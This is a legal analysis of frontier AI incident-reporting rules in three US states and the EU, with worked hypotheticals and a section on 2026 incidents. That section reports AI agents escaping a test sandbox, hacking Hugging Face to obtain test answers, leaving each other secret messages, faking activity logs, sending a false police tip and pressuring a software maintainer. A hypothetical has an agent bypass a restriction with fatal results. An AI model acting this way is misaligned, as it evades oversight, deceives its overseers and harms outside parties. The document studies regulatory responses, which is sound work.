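Suppose three companies each offer one model to the public in California, New York, Illinois and the EU in 2028, and none has trained a larger one. Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model and has $4 billion in revenue. Birch has the same revenue but used 5 × 10^25 operations. Cedar used 2 × 10^26 operations but has only $40 million in revenue.

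| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State safety frameworks and risk summaries | All three states | None | None |
| State transparency reports | All three states | None | Basic version in all three |
| State incident reports | All three states | None | All three states |
| Independent audit | Illinois | None | None |
| UK statutory duties | None | None | None |

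Alder faces nearly all the duplicate demands. It describes the same weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks to three states and the AI Office, and the second and third states add almost no new models or harms. The Illinois audit and the EU's duties on manipulation are additional work. The argument about backup regulators also applies best to Alder, since each of its four regulators could notice a problem that the others missed.

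Birch has no duplicate filings because only the EU covers its model. If the AI Office misses a danger, no state regulator has a duty to look for it. This is a gap in state coverage, because Birch may be as rich as Alder, and better training methods may have made its model just as capable.

Cedar faces both duplicate demands and a gap in the United States. It sends near-identical incident reports to three states, but none of them requires it to assess its model's risks. The EU's AI Office does require an assessment, so Cedar's duties are much heavier in the EU than in the state where it may have its headquarters.

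The UK has no statutory threshold for compute, revenue or harm that would cover any of the three, so its AI Security Institute could test their models only by agreement. It is unclear whether the voluntary federal framework in the United States would cover their models. Crowell & Moring note that the executive order behind it set no compute level for a "covered" model and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

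These results also depend on the companies selling their models in the EU. If Birch withdrew its model from the EU and sold it only in the United States, none of the four laws would require it to assess the model's dangers or report an incident. If Cedar did the same, it would still have to report incidents to three states, but no law would require it to look for the danger before an incident happened.

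## When an incident must be reported, to whom and how fast

Three states would require Cedar to report incidents, but only those on a short list of "critical safety incidents". The EU has its own list of "serious incidents", and an event can be on one list but not the other.

### The states' four kinds of incident

California's act, in AGORA's copy, names four:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
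2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the final text of Illinois's SB 315 contain the same list.

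A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it injures even one person, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. On a plain reading of the acts, harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it passes a much higher threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that deception by a model is the only type of incident a company may have to report before anyone suffers harm. But the model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. A model that openly switched off its monitoring might not count either. Deception during a test of something else, such as hacking skill, could still qualify.

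### What counts as serious in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

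One death is enough to meet the EU definition, even if nobody lost control of the model. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient dies, the event fits the EU definition but probably not the states' definitions. If a model deceives its developer without causing any harm, the developer could have to report it to New York, but the EU definition doesn't cover it because it leaves out near misses.

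If a model with systemic risk is involved in a serious incident, its provider must tell the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these reports. The Code of Practice does, but only for companies that sign it. Meta, which didn't sign, must still report incidents and would have to justify its own interpretation of "undue delay".

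The Code also includes a type of event that the Act's definition doesn't mention. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in an online copy from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists a "serious cybersecurity breach" among the events that signers report. This includes an outsider stealing a model's weights, or a model copying out its own weights.

The Code names theft of model weights and sets a deadline for reporting it. A signer could still argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until it causes one of the Act's four harms, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. The reporting deadline makes this argument weak, and the AI Office could also reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property.

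### Deadlines, clocks and recipients

The table includes Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets separate reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

| Regime | Deadline for first report | Clock starts when the company | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Cal OES |
| New York | 72 hours | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
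| Illinois | 72 hours | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the danger | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm or a rights breach | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
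| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Becomes aware of the incident | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |

The event that starts the reporting deadline can matter as much as the number of days allowed. California's act doesn't define "discovering", so a company might date its discovery from the first alarming log entry or from the end of a two-week investigation. New York and Illinois leave less room for this because they use a reasonable-belief standard. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck reads that standard as requiring a company to act even before it has confirmed any harm.

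New York's clause gives a company 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from a reasonable belief, but doesn't specify which applies if the two come on different days. A company could claim the later date, but that would make the reasonable-belief option almost pointless. Illinois avoids the problem by leaving out the determination.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a company learns that its model caused the incident. If it reads about a power cut on Monday and finds out on Friday that its model caused it, the two days run from Friday. This could give companies a reason not to check whether their models were involved. The Code therefore has signers check police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and help customers and other outsiders to report problems. The state acts require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but don't prescribe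 a method.

None of the state acts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, so a 72-hour clock might start when a support worker reads a customer's complaint, or only once the safety team has read it. This matters for incidents reported by people rather than automated monitors, which made up 38.3% of incidents in a study of cloud services for generative AI cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

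The 24-hour duty applies only after a critical safety incident has happened. Except in cases of deception, this means that someone has already been harmed or a catastrophe has caused damage. If a company learns that its model is about to cause a first death, these clauses don't require it to warn anyone. Other laws might require a warning, and most companies would presumably give one anyway.

The California and New York acts also leave it unclear whether the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, because both make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule. A careful company would send both the notice and the report, since the notice may go to the police and never reach the state's AI office. The Illinois text lacks the "subject to" phrase and more clearly requires both filings.

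### What the reports contain

| Regime | First report | Later reports | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Optional amendment | State officials, who may pass them on; exempt from public records law |
| New York | Same four items | Optional amendment | Same |
| Illinois | Same four items on the state's form | Optional amendment | Same |
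| EU Code of Practice | Seven items, with gaps marked | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and relevant national authorities, under the Act's confidentiality rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No list in the article; may be incomplete | Complete report | National authority, which must notify the Commission |

Companies have to provide very little information on the state forms. The forms don't expressly require the model's name, what the company has done about the problem or whether the danger is over, though a sensible description would include all three.

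The Code's first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to officials. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, and related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

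The states let a company amend its report but don't require it to. If the first report turns out to be wrong, New York might still have the wrong version after the AI Office gets a corrected one.

Developers and members of the public can already file incident reports in California through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Officials must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

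The public will see only yearly summaries that combine incidents and leave out names. The summaries begin in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to keep them vague to avoid identifying a company.

Article 73 creates some duplication within EU law itself. A company that built an emergency triage product on its own frontier model could owe one report about the model to the AI Office and another about the product to a national authority. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) excludes incidents involving general-purpose models, for which the Commission has a separate template. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates that template to November 4, 2025.

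Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, as the original start date, but companies shouldn't rely on that date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Those rules determine which systems are high-risk, so delaying them would also delay Article 73 in practice. In the proposal, the Commission also promised guidance on reporting serious incidents.

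### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose that in February 2027 an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model from the developer in San Francisco. The company has signed the Code. An automated alert goes off at 2 a.m. on a Monday, and by 9 a.m. an engineer has confirmed the theft. Counting from 9 a.m., and treating each day as 24 hours:

- **Hour 0:** The Code's five-day clock starts. It may have started at 2 a.m. if the alert already gave the company good reason to suspect a theft.
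- **Hour 24:** No state requires an urgent notice. The company may fear that the thieves will use the model to attack a power grid, but a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it results in an injury.
- **Hour 72:** No report is due in New York or Illinois.
- **Hour 120:** The first report is due at the AI Office.
- **Day 15:** No report is due in California.
- **Day 33:** The first update is due at the AI Office if the company filed on day 5 and hasn't resolved the incident.

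The California-based company must report the theft to only one of these regulators, the one in Brussels. If it hadn't signed the Code, it might not have to report even there, because the duty would depend on whether the theft itself met the Act's definition. No British frontier AI law requires a report. Cal OES could still learn of the theft if the company volunteered the information or an employee reported it.

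A later injury would change this. If the thieves used the model in June to cause an explosion that hurt someone, the February theft would have resulted in bodily injury, and the state reporting deadlines would start to run once the company knew enough about the connection. The company might never learn of the connection, since the thieves would be running the model on their own computers.

The outcome could also differ if the model had copied its own weights out of the company's systems. If it did so by tricking the company's monitoring, and not during a test designed to provoke this, the event could count as deception. The company would still have to judge whether the escape showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the escape did show this, all three states would be entitled to a report even though nobody was hurt.

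### A hospital outage and a death

Now suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an agent, built on the same company's model, to maintain its computers. The agent has permission to update one server. It gets around a restriction to finish the job and shuts down the system that tells nurses which drugs each patient needs. A patient misses a dose and dies. The deadlines below again treat each day as 24 hours.

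| Hour | Event or deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent shuts down the system | No clock starts, because the developer doesn't know |
| 3 | Patient dies | Still no clock |
| 10 | Hospital tells the developer about the outage but not the death | Code's clock may start if the developer suspects its model |
| 20 | Logs show that the model caused the outage | Code's clock starts |
| 30 | Hospital reports the death; developer learns that two other hospitals face the same danger | State clocks start |
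| 54 | 24 hours after hour 30 | Urgent notice due to a suitable authority |
| 68 | 2 days after hour 20 | First report due at the AI Office if the outage seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| 102 | 72 hours after hour 30 | Reports due in New York and Illinois |
| 260 | 10 days after hour 20 | First report due at the AI Office because of the death, if none was due at hour 68 |
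| 390 | 15 days after hour 30 | Report due in California |

The death happened in France, but the state acts do not limit incident reports to in-state harm. New York's act covers the model because the company also offers it in New York.

The AI Office gets its report at hour 68 if the outage counts as "irreversible", and up to eight days later if it doesn't. If the hospital restored the system from a backup the same afternoon, the company could reasonably treat the outage as reversible and use the ten-day deadline for deaths. If the company switched the agent off at the other two hospitals at hour 31, it would probably still have to give the urgent notice, because that duty arose when it discovered the danger.

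All the state entries in the table assume a loss of control, which the acts don't define. Here the agent broke through a restriction, so the company would have trouble arguing that it had the model under control. If the agent had instead had permission to restart any server and picked the wrong one, the patient would still have died, but the company could call this an ordinary mistake by a model that was doing what its user had allowed. A single death doesn't amount to a catastrophe under the acts, so on that view the AI Office would receive a report but no state would.

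The same is true if a criminal directed the model to attack the hospital. The model would have obeyed its user, so there would probably be no loss of control to report to a state. The Code could require a report of the attack within two or five days, depending on the damage.

Article 73 probably wouldn't apply to a general maintenance agent. If the failed product were a high-risk triage system, its provider, which might not be the model's developer, would report to the French authorities. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own rules for reporting deaths.

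Data-breach and cybersecurity laws add their own deadlines. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organization generally must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many important organizations, including hospitals, to send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A company listed on an American stock exchange normally must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. If the thieves in the first example had also copied European customers' conversations, the GDPR notice would have been due two days before the Code's report. The hospital in Lyon might also have to file its own reports, because losing access to patient records can count as a data breach.

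### When the difference matters

Most of the differences between these deadlines do little harm, because the company must meet the shortest one and each of the others adds only one more filing.

A short deadline is riskier when the company doesn't yet know what happened. Suppose a model turns off a monitoring program and then writes in its log that the program crashed. The model may have lied to hide what it did, or it may have guessed wrong about a program that really was failing. Engineers might have to rerun the task many times to find out. But New York and Illinois require the company to explain why the event qualifies within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The company would have to show why the behavior demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is probably the hardest judgment in the definition.

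An honest mistake in such a report shouldn't lead to a fine, because the states' ban on materially false statements exempts those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. The greater danger may be that a company delays its report for weeks because a cautious lawyer advises that the evidence doesn't yet support a reasonable belief.

The Code includes terms meant to make signers less afraid to report early. Its introduction states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and signers can record which facts they don't have yet. The incident sections of the state acts offer no similar assurance, though New York's act lets a large developer argue later that someone else was responsible.

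Early filings can also leave regulators with different explanations of the same incident. In the Lyon example, the company might blame the model in its reports to New York and Illinois at hour 102, then discover a week later that the hospital had set the agent's permissions wrongly. California's report, due at hour 390, would include that finding. New York and Illinois would receive it only if the company chose to amend its reports.

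### Fast notice, fuller report

California's legislature wanted prompt reports so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to new dangers. The equivalent passage in New York's act mentions only monitoring, yet New York gives companies a fifth as long to report as California does.

A fast report is most valuable when officials can do something that the developer can't. After a theft of weights, they could warn other AI companies about the intruder. Suppose the same intruder is already inside another company's network and has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of reaching its weights each day. The chance that the weights are still safe is 73% after three days (0.9^3), 59% after five and 21% after 15. If the first company reported only at California's 15-day deadline, the warning would probably come too late. A fast report to the government adds much less if the developer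 can end the danger by switching off its own model.

A short notice followed by a full report would keep most of the benefit of speed without forcing a company to guess at causes. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for security incidents works this way, and so does Article 73, which accepts an incomplete first report. Article 73 also gives companies a reason to file early, because until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate a high-risk system in a way that alters it and could affect later analysis of the causes. A short notice would let engineers start that kind of investigation sooner.

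The Code follows the same principle less closely, because its first report already includes seven items. The state acts require the short notice but not the full report.

An incident that stays unresolved for a year would require about 13 follow-up reports to the AI Office, many of which might contain nothing new. The Code limits this by treating an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, even if the harm can't be undone, so a theft of weights wouldn't need updates forever. Companies might also file a nearly empty notice for every odd log entry, and a small state office might not be able to tell which ones were urgent. A deadline for the second report would help with the missing detail but wouldn't reduce the number of notices.

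New York's office could use its rule-making power to require a second report. That power also covers "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency, so the office might be able to require notice of a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. A company could challenge such a rule by arguing that the legislature deliberately limited theft reports to cases of death or injury. In California, the legislature would probably have to make the change itself.

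## How the regimes handled the incidents of 2026

The theft and the death in Lyon are invented, but the incidents in this section are real. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt. California's emergency office said SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, but OpenAI reported it to the AI Office in Brussels.

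### The breach of Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could accurately measure how good they were at hacking. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the open internet was through one internal service. OpenAI had told the models to hack, KQED notes, but had not told them to leave the sandbox. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, which they inferred might be storing the answers to their test.

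The main dates come from KQED, Mission Local, Arnold and Llerena, and a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026):

- **May:** OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.
- **June to July:** Agents in an internal test gained internet access without permission.
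- **July 9–13:** The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and got inside Hugging Face's servers.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the breach. It said an AI agent had conducted the whole attack, but didn't yet know whose.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that it hadn't released.
- **July 30:** Anthropic, which had searched its own test records after OpenAI's announcement, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations.
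- **Late August:** The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the breach, for which OpenAI had given them access.

The investigation found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had worked together, leaving each other secret messages on a message board. Some also faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

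### Why California required no report

On August 10, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

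Deception by a model is the only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that does not require actual harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI went through each element of the deception clause and thought OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The table gives the arguments on each side, including KQED's reading of the second element.

| Element | Reason to think the breach meets it | Reason to doubt it |
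|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The test measured hacking skill in a sandbox and wasn't meant to provoke an attack on a real company | OpenAI was running a safety evaluation and had asked for hacking |
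| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The models broke into another company without supervision | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

The evidence on deception has strengthened since July. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding about faked logs suggests that some had, and OpenAI relies on such logs to monitor its agents. Snow testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood published.

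On the second element, Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better than KQED's. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the clause excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behavior is deceiving the developer. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking skill, which is a different kind of misconduct.

They consider the third element the hardest to satisfy, because the breach came nowhere near causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the clause concerns what an incident shows about risk, not how much harm it did. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe that the act lists, and OpenAI evidently hadn't expected its models to carry one out. However, the act sets no baseline for judging whether risk has "increased". A company that had already rated its model as very dangerous could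 argue that it learned nothing new from an escape, and on that reading it would have less to report than a company that had thought its model safer.

Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism of the clause is that a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, until someone has investigated. The law therefore makes notice depend on the results of an investigation that the notice might have prompted.

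Legislators may not have noticed that the deception clause was relevant. The background paper for the August hearing describes SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, the only category that could have applied.

A duty to report would have changed little in this case. The 15 days would have ended on August 5 at the latest, counting from OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI had already published most of the information required by the state's short form on July 21. The gap matters more when a company would rather not disclose an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

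### One definition in three states

California had the only state frontier law in force, since the New York and Illinois acts don't take effect until January 2027. All three acts define a critical safety incident identically, so if Cal OES read the definition correctly, OpenAI would not have had to report to any of the three states even if all of them had been in force. New York's shorter reporting deadline would therefore not have applied.

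The three laws share this gap because legislators copied the definition from one another before they had seen an incident like this one. The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, counted a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as a possible safety incident. That clause didn't require deception, but it did require evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so it might not have covered the breach either. New York dropped the clause in its March 2026 amendments.

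State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader, vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. Governor Newsom's office replied that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

The three state acts appeal to companies mainly because they share wording, so one legal analysis covers all of them. The shared wording also means that the second and third acts cover no kinds of incident that the first doesn't. The agencies could still interpret the same words differently, as the bank examiners did. An official in New York who had read about the faked logs might decide that a similar breach in 2027 qualifies as an incident.

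### What OpenAI reported in Europe

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, Lawfare, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's filings so far are consistent with this.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv's September 18 article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the article doesn't give the date of the filing. Foo reported for Reuters at the end of July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It knew of its models' involvement by July 21, so its first report was due by July 26.

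OpenAI filed no formal report on a second incident, which involved RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download ready-made code. In September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no incident report.

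OpenAI said publicly that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim about exploiting flaws. If this is right, the event did no serious harm and the Act required no report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attack might not count as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition leaves out near misses. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the term fairly narrowly.

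Published accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident to the EU. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, produced about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported in September, citing Reuters, that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a filing. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts cite the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may be wrong about which incident the report concerned.

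If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have done so months after the event. Regnier wouldn't give the date. The company confirmed the incident publicly on September 5, and Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. It is also unclear which deadline would apply. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so none of the Code's categories clearly fits.

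The wiki is a good example of the incidents Herbosch's conclusion covers. Hundreds of agents coordinating on a website their developer doesn't watch could be an important warning, but under a definition based on harm, the coordination is reportable only if it leads to harm.

### Does the AI Act apply to tests?

OpenAI's filing doesn't prove that the law required one, since a cautious company might report anyway. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, and the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests.

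Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes for this reason that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. This contradicts Herbosch. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees with Küsters. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

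The other side has three arguments.

One argument is that a model loses the exemption once it is on the market. The trade group DIGITAL SME says GPT-5.6 Sol has been released in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents. But some of the agents' activity began in June, and DW reported that GPT-5.6 did not launch until July. OpenAI also says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web.

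Another argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking a real company is certainly operating in those conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape.

A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but the Commission argues that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

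Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves its controlled environment.

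The Commission's approach would cover the breach, but luck would decide whether the Act applies. If two companies ran the same badly contained test and one model escaped and damaged a French company, the Act would apply only to the company whose model escaped, though both had taken the same risk. A duty to assess and reduce risks should apply before an escape, when the company can still prevent it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans seem to recognise this, since they suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

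### From questions to a possible investigation

By early September the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. MLex describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on October 14 that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

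Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients the same day. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists its questions:

- How many incidents were there?
- Where did they affect the EU?
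- How had each company changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response?
- Are new frontier models becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest?

These questions are much better than the four items on California's form, and companies have a reason to answer them properly, because since August the Commission has been able to fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

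On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, nearly five months after the breach, the Commission had announced no finding that either company broke the law.

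Besides the research exemption, timing could prevent a fine for the breach itself. The Commission's power to fine began about three weeks after the attack, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct. That argument would be harder to make about incomplete answers in the autumn or safeguards OpenAI still hadn't fixed.

The Act lets the Commission demand that a model be restricted or withdrawn from the market. Scannell, however, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model from the European market, and doubts that it can do much beyond fining companies. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups that calls for the full range of measures, up to market removal. Removal is a poor remedy here, though, because the model that escaped was never on sale.

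The office is also small. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of independent scientists advises the office. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on October 9 to discuss models escaping control. The experts warned that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

### How the incidents came to light

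The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in 2026, and incident reporting laws did little to bring them to light.

| Incident | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later identified its models |
| OpenAI agents occupy a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers found it |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | May | Independent security researchers reported it in September |
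| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | The government learned of it in September |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | Before July 30 | Anthropic reviewed its past tests |
| Claude model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later |
| Claude model attacks a real software project | July | The UK AI Security Institute was running the test |

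*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government, which was responsible for the portal, heard about it three months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and a Business Times report from the same month describe a delay of about two months, which the police called "unacceptable".

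Better definitions in California or EU law alone wouldn't have fixed either delay. The AI laws require a developer to tell its own regulator about an incident, not the people whose systems its model entered. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have told Cal OES, but nothing in the act would have required Cal OES to tell the Australian government. The act's clause on sharing reports doesn't mention foreign governments. A false tip to the police fits none of the definitions, and Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law. Requiring developers to notify victims directly would help victims more than requiring reports to another regulator.

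### When the tester is a public body

The incident in Britain happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

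According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the institute had allowed internet access in line with its standard testing procedures, so the model hadn't escaped from anything. The institute had also run the test with the model's cyber safeguards off. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

No regime clearly required anyone to report the incident. The American state acts require a report of deception only when a model deceives its own developer, and this model deceived a stranger during a third party's test. The EU's definition of a reportable incident requires serious harm. No British frontier AI law required the institute to publish anything, but it did. Anthropic also published its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

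The institute learned things about the model that a developer's written report might never have included, but its test also exposed a stranger to an attack. The same Reuters story mentions a separate incident in which Irregular, a private testing company, connected OpenAI's agents to the internet by mistake. Outside testing is one benefit of having several regimes, but each additional tester is another organization that has to contain the model. In the British case, the overseer would also have had to report on itself, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it did.

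### What the extra regimes added

The state laws added nothing in the Hugging Face case, because the only one in force didn't apply. The EU law gave the AI Office a formal report that, on Cal OES's reading, no American state was entitled to, and the power to ask follow-up questions under threat of fines. This supports the view that a second regime helps when its rules differ from the first's, but the support is weakened because OpenAI had its own reasons to disclose a breach that Hugging Face had already made public. In the RubyGems case, the AI Office received no report and learned what had happened from others.

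Older laws not written for frontier models have also been useful. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI breach. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. None of these actions depends on whether a model used deceptive techniques or whether a test was designed to elicit them.

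Most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face published its account before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later, though no American frontier law appears to have required it to. Anthropic then reviewed its old tests and found three incidents it might otherwise never have noticed, and Meta disclosed one too. KQED had warned in July that silence from the other developers didn't mean they had nothing to report, which soon proved correct.

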